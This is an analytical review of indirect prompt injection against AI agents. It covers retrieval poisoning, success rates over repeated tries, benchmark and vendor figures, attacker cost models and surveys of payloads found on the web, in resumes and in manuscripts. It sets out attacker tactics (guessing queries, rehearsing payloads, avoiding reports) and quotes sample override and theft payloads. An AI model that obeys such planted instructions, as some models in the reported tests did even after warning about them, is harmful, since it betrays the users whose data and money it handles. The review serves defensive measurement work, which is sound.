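The simple injection is a better guide than MIRAGE to how often an agent would read a payload, because MIRAGE is meant to produce false answers, not to take control of an agent. For questions about one fact, the simple injection used the same imagined questions as MIRAGE and was read almost as often, except in the biomedical collection. An attacker may therefore get a good read rate just by having a language model list likely questions and including them in the text. Both attacks did worse when one document had to serve many different questions.

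The attacker still has to know which subject users will ask about. Every question in these tests was about the document that the attack started from, so the percentages don't cover users who asked about something else. Chen and colleagues don't report what the attack costs, but their method produces at most 120 drafts per document, using a model that anyone can download. An assistant that reads more results to be thorough is also more likely to read the false document. In the biomedical collection, the false document about one fact reached the top 20 in 95.1% of trials.

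Ordinary prose also worked well across embedding models. Text the researchers optimized with an OpenAI model reached the top five in 75.1% of cases on another developer's model. They think prose transfers better than strings of odd words because it captures the subject rather than exploiting one model's quirks. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would probably do better with prose.

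An attacker who knows only part of the question falls between these two cases. According to *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), two randomly chosen terms from a question were enough to get planted text into the results for 39.5% of 162 long scientific questions. Short questions left the attacker less to guess because a few terms could make up nearly the whole question.

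*KidnapRAG* (2026) points out that research assistants often display the search terms they generate and the sources they read. This makes guessing easier, because an attacker can ask such an assistant about the chosen subject, note what it searches for, and publish a page to match. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) bases its attack on assistants naming their sources, which shows the attacker where to publish. This works for public web content, but an outsider can't see what an assistant searches for in the buyer's mailbox.

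A different kind of attack hides documents. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, added ten tokens to genuine documents to make searches miss them, without knowing the questions or the embedding model. Preparing each document took about 23 seconds. On six of seven embedding models, the share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. An attacker who can edit competing documents, as on a wiki, could use this to make the planted text more likely to be retrieved, though the effect is small.

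Promoting a document this way was much harder. When Li and Cao's team reversed the method to bring an unrelated document into the top 50, the success rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. They don't expect the reversed method to raise the ranking of a document that is already relevant. An attacker who knows neither the question nor the subject therefore still has no reliable way to get a payload read.

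### Searches that use more than similarity

The retrieval-barrier study tested only systems that rank documents by their embeddings. Many products use a *hybrid search*, which also counts matching keywords, or a *reranker*, a second model that reads the best candidates and reorders them. These products also tend to split long documents into passages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that a planted document may match the question well as a whole and still fail, because the passage containing the payload has to pass each stage on its own. The matching words and the instruction could end up in different passages.

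Evidence is mixed on how much this hinders an attacker. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple hybrid search blocked every attempt by one class of attack, which optimized pairs of planted documents using the embedding model's internals. But *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) reports success rates of more than 40% against both a hybrid search and a reranker, in a test with 50 questions. Its attacker must be able to see which documents the victim's system returns, and uses them to train an imitation of the whole search, which takes more work than buying embedding calls.

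An attacker who guesses the question can satisfy a keyword search by including the question's words. Hybrid search therefore hinders strings of odd tokens more than relevant prose, and it probably adds more work for an attacker who can't predict the question's wording.

### Ranking on the web

A planted web page has to get through more steps than a planted email before an agent reads it. A search engine has to find and index the page, then rank it above others on the same subject. The agent then has to choose it from the results, usually after seeing only a title and a short extract. Search engines rank pages partly by their text, but also by things like links from other sites and the domain's reputation, which an attacker can't create by adding a few well-chosen tokens to the page.

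Several papers show that attackers can influence the later steps. *SCI-Defense* (2026) summarizes earlier work on *generative engine optimization*, which means rewriting pages so that AI search tools use them more. Adding citations, quotations or statistics made a source up to about 40% more visible in the generated answers. The paper also cites a demonstration in which planted text pushed competitors down in commercial search products. *GEO-Bench* (2026) cites another study, in which attacks on product rankings carried over to commercial AI search engines.

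These results help an attacker only once the search tool returns the page. None of this research measures what an attacker would have to spend to get that far, for example by putting a new page among the first ten results for a common question. Nor does it measure how often agents open a result in that position. Without both figures, nobody can calculate a cost per success for web search, although the retrieval-barrier study makes that calculation possible for a mailbox.

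Competition probably makes it harder to get a planted page read on the web, as it does in a document store. Zscaler's fake library site, for example, ranked well for an invented name. But questions that are easy to rank for are often ones that few people ask. Suppose 50 agents a month search for an obscure error message, and 80% of them read a planted page that ranks first. The page is then read 40 times a month. If 100,000 agents a month search for a popular product, but only 0.01% of them read a planted page because it ranks so low, that page is read 10 times. The obscure question is the better target in this example, although it can't bring in more than 50 readings a month.

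An attacker can avoid much of the cost of getting a page to rank in search results by posting a review on a popular marketplace or buying an expired domain. The planted text may still not reach the model, because some browsing tools pass on only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the request. If a buyer asks about prices, such a tool may leave out a review about delivery times, even if her assistant opens the page.

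## How often do agents obey, and how many tries does an attacker need?

An agent that reads a payload may ignore the instruction, warn the user, or start the attacker's task and get stuck. To measure the attack success rate (q), researchers plant a payload in the material for a task, run an agent on the task many times, and count the runs in which the attack reaches its goal. StakeBench, a test of shopping agents, scores each run by what the agent did and the state of the shop afterward, so an attack counts as failed if the agent announces a purchase but never places the order.

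### Tries, scenarios and attackers

A 5% success rate can mean that 5% of tries worked, that 5% of scenarios had a weakness, or that 5% of attackers eventually succeeded. A scenario here is one combination of an agent, a user's task and a place for the payload.

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 scenarios with 50 tries each, 1,000 tries in all. Thirty tries succeed, ten in each of three scenarios, and none succeed in the other 17. The success rate per try is 3%, but the rate per scenario is 15%, because at least one try succeeded in three of the 20. An attacker who gets five tries at a randomly chosen scenario has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

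The success rate per try matters most to an attacker who mails a payload to thousands of people, while an attacker who wants one particular person's files needs to know the chance of succeeding at least once in the number of tries they can make.

Anthropic's browser tests show how misleading it can be to mix these rates. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and without added safeguards, 8.0% of individual attacks worked. For the later Opus 4.6, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, gives a browser figure of 80.41%. This figure probably counts environments in which any attack succeeded, because the digest gives another model's rate as one in 148, and 119 out of 148 is 80.41%. Some of the tenfold gap between the two models may be real, but these two figures are not enough to tell how much.

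Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser across 129 scenarios and reported an attack success rate of 3.70% without its "Auto Mode" safeguards. This rate is probably per attempt rather than per scenario, since four scenarios out of 129 would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%.

### From one try to many

If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one success is

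1 − (1 − q)^k

If each try independently has a q = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes k = 100 tries has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance.

Real tries are not independent. In the invented test above, applying the formula to the average success rate of 3% gives an attacker a 78% chance of succeeding within 50 tries. The true chance is about 15%, because the attack never works in 17 of the 20 scenarios. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates how much repeated tries help.

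Tries can depend on each other in other ways too. A filter that detects a payload once will probably detect it again. But an *adaptive* attacker changes the payload after each failure, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Published results show how far the formula can be off. The last column applies it to the rate for one try.

| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | If tries were independent |
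|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a test by the security company Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which cites the system card (the report on testing that a developer releases with a model) that Anthropic published in February 2026. The last two rows come from a passage on Opus 5 that the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Their one-try rates are so small that rounding alone could move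 the predictions by a percentage point.

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, and the gap is much wider in the two rows with 100 or more tries. If tries against Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight instead of 200.

An attacker who cares only about the number of victims therefore does better by spreading tries over many targets. At Opus 4.5's single-try success rate of 4.7%, one try in each of 100 scenarios would bring 4.7 successes on average. A hundred tries in the same scenario would compromise at most one victim, with a 63% chance of doing so. An attacker who wants a particular victim can't spread tries this way, and each further try adds less to the chance of success.

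### What developers have reported

The Gray Swan benchmark behind the last two rows contains 1,130 unique attacks across 28 scenarios, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That is about 40 attacks per scenario. The scenarios cover coding, tool use, and graphical interfaces, where an agent uses windows and buttons as a person would.

Anthropic also published results for other companies' models on this benchmark. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5. This comparison is fairer than one based on each company's own tests because the models faced the same benchmark. But Anthropic competes with the other two companies, and the scores don't include any protections a company builds into the product around its model.

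Other figures separate the results by *surface*, the kind of environment the agent works in. They are all for Anthropic's models, but the tests changed over time, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Model and surface | What the rate counts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Tries | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Tries, 200 in all | 0% | Not needed |
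| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success within 200 tries | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | Probably environments | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Probably environments | 0.68% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Tries | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, browser | Probably tries | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment but usually obeyed the attacker in another, so a buyer would have learned very little from a single rate for the model. Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces too. With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer, single tries succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview and 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6.

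The rise in attack success rate between the two coding rows, from 0% to 7.03%, is at least as likely to come from a difference between the tests as from Anthropic's models getting worse. VentureBeat reports that the attacks on Opus 4.8 came from an adaptive attacker in Gray Swan's Shade tool, but describes the earlier test as a constrained coding environment. A stronger attacker can raise the success rate even if the model has improved.

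The perfect scores are also uncertain. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with the safeguards on. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might try, a true failure rate of up to 2.3% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Real attackers can also look for scenarios that the testers didn't think of.

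Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a newer model released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also says that, in at least some circumstances, the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where Opus 4.6 had also done badly in February.

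*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of single tries that failed, then q, the chance that one try succeeds, is 2.87%, and an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent tries. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's because the attacks were different.

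A low attack success rate on an old test may show only that the test's attacks are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on common robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that its existing methods were too slow to uncover.

### What benchmarks let the attacker control

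Independent researchers have built their own tests, and each gives the attacker different powers. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agents with tools, the user usually states exactly what the agent should do. Liang, Hu and colleagues point out in *SIEVE* that the injected instructions vary mainly in how they are framed. For example, one version states the command directly, another tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and a third imitates a system message.

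AgentLure, a newer benchmark, gives the agent tasks that it can complete only by acting on what it reads. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The document with the correct account number also contains an instruction to send a "service fee" to the attacker. Both payments use the same tool and rely on the same document, so the malicious one is hard to tell from the legitimate one. AgentLure's eight types of attack include payloads in an agent's memory, in a skill, and in work handed from one agent to another.

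The choice of benchmark can greatly change the measured attack success rate. When Liang and colleagues tested their own defense, attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time on AgentDojo and 5.94% on AgentLure, about 17 times as often. They used a different language model for each benchmark, so the choice of benchmark may not explain the whole difference.

Liang and colleagues also report the success rate for whichever of the eight types worked best. That rate is closer to what an attacker would get after some practice, because they would stop using the seven less effective types.

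WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, restricts what the attacker can do. StakeBench goes further and confines the attacker to reviews, ratings and seller information. *Who Pays the Price?* argues that a test that lets the attacker change any part of a page measures a danger that real reviewers and sellers don't pose.

Even with these limits, indirect attacks in StakeBench succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs. StakeBench tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its 264 cases cover 12 product categories, and each case ran three times on each of the four set-ups, for a total of 3,168 runs. For comparison, the cases include some direct attacks, in which the payload is in the user's own request.

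Several things could explain why these rates are so much higher than Anthropic's. Both language models date from 2025. The researchers also discarded many draft attacks after trial runs, partly because agents couldn't carry them out reliably or the results were hard to judge. They ran these trials on other models to avoid tuning the attacks to the ones under test, but the selection may still have favored attacks that work. The payloads also often asked for things close to shopping, such as choosing a particular product, and the researchers found that success depended on how well the attacker's goal fitted the user's and on when in the task the agent met the payload.

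Swapping one language model for another had a different effect in NanoBrowser than in BrowserUse. The value of q therefore depends on the whole agent, and a developer's figure for a model alone may not hold in someone else's product.

StakeBench separately records whether the user's own task went wrong. Attacks on users succeeded in roughly half of the runs but left the task largely intact. A shopper who receives the headphones she asked for has little reason to suspect that her agent also disclosed her address, so the payload can stay in place and work on the next shopper's agent.

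Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks along nine dimensions, each with two categories, such as hidden or visible text and trusted or untrusted sources. The nine benchmarks combined had no test case for 13% of the possible pairings of categories. The researchers then changed selected properties of 40 AgentDojo cases from an office setting, and some of the altered attacks succeeded where the originals had failed. Even a benchmark with thousands of cases can therefore omit the kind of attack that would work.

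### The same payload in different channels

These results can't show whether an agent is more likely to obey an instruction in an email than the same instruction on a web page. Anthropic's figures compare surfaces, and an agent on one surface can read from several channels. For example, a coding agent can read web pages, and a browsing agent can open webmail. The agent's tools and tasks also differ between surfaces. AgentLure includes different routes, but its payloads also differ between routes.

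The channel itself may matter. In the Enron mailbox test described earlier, a group of cooperating agents leaked keys far more often than a single agent, perhaps because the agent that ran the code had received it from another agent. Developers also train models to weight parts of their input differently.

To test directly whether the channel affects how often an agent obeys, researchers would use the same agent, user request and payload throughout. They would place the payload in an email, an invitation, a shared document, a web page and a code repository in turn, and make sure that the agent read it each time. To distinguish a 1% success rate from a 2% rate with 80% power at the 5% significance level, they would need about 2,300 runs per channel. If each run costs 10 cents in model fees, the test would cost an affordable $230 per channel.

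### What another try costs

The number of tries matters only in relation to their price. The entries below follow from how each channel works, not from measurements.

| Where the attacker tries | Price of another try | What the attacker sees after a failure | What limits the number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent that the attacker runs | Model fees for one run | Everything the agent wrote and did | Money, and the vendor's monitoring |
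| Repeated emails to one person | About a cent, plus new accounts if the old ones are blocked | Usually nothing | The recipient's suspicion |
| A web page that waits for visitors | Nothing | At most a visit in the server's log | The number of agents that come |
| An issue on a public code project | Nothing | Sometimes the agent's public reply | Maintainers who delete issues or block accounts |

Attackers usually do best to test their payloads, and fail, on their own copy of the target. Khan developed his attack on Cline's issue-sorting agent on a copy of the repository. At 10 cents a run, $100 pays for 1,000 runs, enough to try 50 payloads 20 times each. But 20 runs are a weak test of a payload, because one that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20.

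Suppose the attacker nevertheless finds a payload that works 5% of the time when read, to replace one that works 0.2% of the time. Emails cost one cent each, and agents read 20% of them. Without rehearsal, each success costs $25. With rehearsal, each success costs $1 plus a share of the $100 spent on rehearsal. The rehearsal pays for itself after about 420 emails, so the expense hardly matters to a bulk sender.

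Testing payloads before an attack is also getting cheaper. Pogorelec reports that tokens for Haiku 5.5 cost 90% less than tokens for Haiku 4.5 in requests of up to 100,000 tokens.

The attacker's test copy never matches the victim's agent exactly. The buyer's company may have written its own standing instructions, connected different tools or switched on extra safeguards, and her assistant may remember earlier conversations. An attack that works 5% of the time in rehearsal could work 1% of the time in her mailbox, or not at all. Testing on a commercial product also leaves a record with the vendor, which an attacker can avoid by running an open model on a private machine.

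Repeated emails to one person are nearly free, but each failure may expose the attacker. Let p be the chance that one email succeeds, which is r·q, and let d be the chance that an email which fails leads the victim to report the sender. If a report ends the attack, the chance of succeeding before that happens, however many emails the attacker sends, is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

With a read rate of 20% and an attack success rate of 1%, each email has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. If nobody reports them, 1,000 emails give an 86% chance of at least one success. If one failed email in 100 leads to a report that ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success can't exceed 17%, however many emails they send. Cutting the risk of a report to one in 1,000 raises that limit to 67%. A targeted attacker can therefore gain more by making an email unremarkable than by sending a hundred more.

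The formula assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently, which favors the attacker. If the buyer's assistant resists one version of a payload because of how it handles all outside mail, a slightly different version will probably fail too.

Each time an agent visits a web page, the attacker gets another try at no extra cost. If agents read the page 40 times a month and each reading has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 33% chance of at least one success in a month and a 91% chance in six months. The agents work for different people on different tasks, so these tries are closer to independent than a series of emails to one person. But if most of the visitors use the same product, they may all resist the payload for the same reason. The attacker can also change the page between visits to test different versions on real agents, but with 40 readings a month, comparing two versions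 could take years.

In all these channels, an attacker learns of a success when stolen data or a payment arrives, but a failure is harder to interpret. If nothing arrives after an email, the assistant may never have read it, may have ignored the instruction, or may have obeyed until a safeguard stopped it. An unread email needs to match the buyer's likely questions better, while an ignored instruction needs different wording. For a web page, a server log shows that something opened it, although a search engine's crawler can look much like an agent.

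## Which channels have attackers been seen to use?

Most evidence on how people use indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory comes from public web pages, because anyone can download them and search for planted instructions. Researchers have also found such instructions in job applications and scientific manuscripts. Most of the instructions found on the web are harmless or defensive, and few of these findings show that a model followed the instructions.

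### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, individual sites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine payloads; tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. The payloads appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

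The researchers then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 payloads on 11,722 pages. They used only Common Crawl to estimate how common payloads are, because they had searched Censys and Shodan only for pages containing suspicious phrases.

The Common Crawl payloads came from three kinds of people:

| Who added the payload | Payloads | Share | Pages | Hosts |
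|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone contributing a listing, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| A commenter or other user | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

A site operator can add a payload to every page with one change to the server, which inflates the count in the first row. If we count by host instead, commenters account for 28% of the total. Even so, 220 payloads is a small number for a free channel. Moderators may have deleted others before the archive copied the pages.

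More than half of the operators' payloads were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that receives only the page's text wouldn't read them. Someone trying to hijack a shopping assistant would therefore do better to put the payload in the page, but headers make sense for an operator who wants to deter programs that copy sites in bulk.

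### Mostly pranks and defenses

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 payloads by purpose. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Payloads | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not use this page for training |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a certain phrase in the job application |
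| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something arbitrary |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Praise this product, or cite this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions or secret keys |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but a good deal of it is self-defense. The most common payload in the collection is a request for random numbers, and one site uses the same request in a notice against training AI on its content. A smaller group of 157 payloads contains destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Many of these read like jokes, but they would be serious if an agent with the right privileges obeyed them.

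People with something to sell had a clearer motive. About 10% of the collection, or 1,521 payloads, was meant to improve a reputation, and 1,040 of those payloads promote content or products. Only 13 payloads were written to steal data. Nine of those were meant to extract the system's instructions, which are seldom worth much money, and four were meant to extract secrets such as access keys.

The payloads come from a much smaller number of people. 54 templates account for 95% of the collection. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so a single operator or a shared piece of software could explain half of them.

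Many of the payloads had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93.1% of the pages already carried a payload three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. These figures overstate how long a typical payload lasts, because the researchers started with payloads that were still online in October 2025. A payload that a moderator deleted after a day would probably have been missed.

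Payloads were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job boards and shops were partial exceptions, with higher rates even among fairly popular sites. A payload on an obscure site may stay up for years without an agent ever opening the page.

### How often models followed these payloads

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such payloads work. They picked 100 distinct ones and asked 13 language models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the payload instead of summarizing the page.

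| What the model received | Followed the payload | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A snapshot that outlines the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many runs on HTML and raw responses failed because the input was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so errors don't explain the gap. The researchers think that code and layout give a model clues that a passage is hidden, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Stripping the code can also remove comments and headers. If some payloads disappeared with them, the rate among models that received a payload as plain text would be higher than 3.9%.

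The three smallest models followed payloads in 8.0% of plain-text runs. They accounted for 50 of the 81 successes across all four forms, while the two closed-source models accounted for five. In six runs, a model warned about the payload but still followed it.

These rates can't substitute for the attack success rate (q) of an agent. The models had no tools, and following the payload often meant only printing nonsense or changing language. A model that does that might still refuse to send money. On the other hand, most people who wrote these payloads were not trying very hard, and a determined attacker would test the wording first.

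### What security companies found

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. Its researchers used Gemini to sort the matches and then checked them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing with AI search tools, and pages that tried to keep agents away. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. Some site owners only wanted a summary to include useful context.

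Google also found a small number of payloads meant to steal data or destroy files, most of them apparently experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. Google's explanation is economic: injection used to be difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's action reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

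The number of malicious payloads that Google detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number for either month, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. We therefore can't tell from the percentage how common these payloads are on the open web, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes as slowly filling up with traps for agents.

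The security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes payloads containing instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation, delete a backup folder, hand over an access key, or open a site's administration page. Most of the others were meant to promote someone or stop the AI from answering.

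Several of the ten payloads that Sewani presents as attacks don't look like attacks. The one that asks for an access key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of one. Another asks for a poem about corn, and a third for the word "cows". He writes that every payload leads to a real-world action, but he doesn't identify a victim or an agent that took such an action.

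Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, contains the most convincing example of a criminal motive. The attacker hid a message on a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The message was meant to convince AI systems that review advertisements that a compliance team had already approved this one. The attacker repeated it in 24 ways, including invisible characters, several languages and encoded text, so that a filter would have to catch every version.

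The main difficulty of the web as a channel is attracting agents to the page. A scammer who targets an advertisement reviewer avoids this because the reviewer checks every submission, and one approval could put the scam in front of many human buyers. However, Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertisement reviewer in real use.

Unit 42 lists twelve other cases. Four tried to make an agent spend money by subscribing to a service, donating, buying running shoes or sending $5,000. Others were closer to the pranks in Common Crawl. Across Unit 42's data, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

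These results depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its payloads in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of theirs, or 1.5%, as visible to a person. The reports also overlap, so adding their counts would be misleading. The $5,000 PayPal request in Unit 42's list comes from the same site as Forcepoint's, and a request to print "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and the Common Crawl study. Both security companies sell protection against these attacks. The two campaigns Zscaler found, described earlier, are better evidence of criminal intent than most of these pages.

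### Job applications

Job applicants have a reason to influence an AI system that screens resumes, and they know that a person or program will process what they send. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that employs one of the researchers. Their detector looked for hidden text, then used a language model to judge whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

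More than 90% of these contained hidden skills, experience or job requirements, with no instruction to the AI. This hidden text is meant to fool the screening system, but it doesn't count as a payload in the sense used here. About 140 resumes, or 0.07% of the total, contained instructions, such as an order to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

Hiding text in resumes is also older than AI screening. The share of resumes with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were probably trying to beat keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned to look for it.

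Both the 1% and the 0.07% are approximate. In a manual check, about 14% of the resumes that the detector flagged were false positives. The researchers also inspected 100 resumes that had passed both this detector and a second one and found no hidden manipulation, which they take as a sign that their count is a minimum. But a sample of 100 is too small to settle this, because up to 3% of the passed resumes could still contain manipulation that both detectors missed, which would be more than the researchers found.

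Instructions to an AI were still almost 90 times as common per resume as payloads were per web page, although the detection methods differ too much for an exact comparison. The economics of the two channels could explain a large gap. An applicant pays nothing to add white text, the screening system processes every application, and an interview is worth a lot to the applicant. The main drawback is the risk of being caught, because a resume carries its author's name.

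The benefit may also shrink as more people use the same tactic. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when applicants were similar in quality and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

### Scientific manuscripts

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, to influence peer reviewers who use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts, one more than the original report. Some authors simply demanded a positive review in white text, while others supplied a detailed evaluation framework. The true number may be higher, since an author can include the instruction in the copy sent to reviewers and leave it out of the public one.

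There is little sign that these instructions helped. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that demanded a positive review with no negatives. The language model wrote a very positive review but still mentioned negatives. It also rated the paper highly without the hidden text, so the positive review can't be attributed to the instruction.

The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had more success when they used the method on their own reviewers. For the 2026 conference, they hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would subtly change any review a language model wrote. The Transmitter reports that this identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, over violations of its policy on AI-written reviews.

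ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) provides the clearest evidence here that language models follow hidden text in documents on a large scale outside the laboratory. It doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. The organizers say the method was easy to get around and was publicly known for almost the entire review period. They also had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. They controlled the documents, the reviewers were supposed to read them, and the hidden text asked only for a slight change of wording, which is a much smaller request than sending money or files.

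### Attempts, successes and losses

A payload on a page proves only that someone attempted an attack. To show that the attack succeeded, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent did, such as its log or an unexplained payment. Even then, someone has to establish what the victim lost as a result.

Nearly all the web cases are attempts. Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 document no case of an agent carrying out a malicious payload for a real user, and the summarization runs took place in a controlled test. The resume counts also measure attempts, since finding a hidden instruction doesn't establish whether it got the applicant an interview.

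The ICML case had real consequences, although the people who planted the instructions were defending the review process. The altered version of Cline also reached users, but nobody has confirmed that the attack began with prompt injection.

For email, the field evidence described so far shows only attempts, in the form of phishing messages with hidden instructions that Barracuda found. EchoLeak worked on a real product, but only researchers are reported to have used it. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which an attack succeeded every time against a single email summarizer with no safeguards. That success rate applies only to the system tested and doesn't measure how often criminals send such emails.

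### Why the counts favor the web

Google chose to study the public web partly because it is "particularly easy to observe". Anyone with enough computing power can download Common Crawl and count payloads, but nobody outside a company can search its employees' mailboxes, calendars and shared folders. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) treats the data in Google's office products as a channel for these attacks. Google can look for payloads there, but independent researchers can't check what it finds.

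Differences in detection rates can reverse the apparent order of two channels. Suppose attackers put payloads on 1,000 web pages and in 100,000 emails. Researchers find 500 of the pages by crawling half of them, but learn of only one email in 10,000, or 10 in total. The published figures would suggest that attackers used the web 50 times as often as email, when they had used email 100 times as often as the web.

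Crawls are also more likely to find payloads that stay up longer. A crawler that visits each page once a month will find a payload that stays up all year, but it has only about a one in 30 chance of finding one that a moderator deletes after a day. Crawls therefore tend to miss payloads in comments and wiki edits and find the ones that operators leave on their own sites. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and crawls can miss payloads that attackers show only to visitors that look like AI agents.

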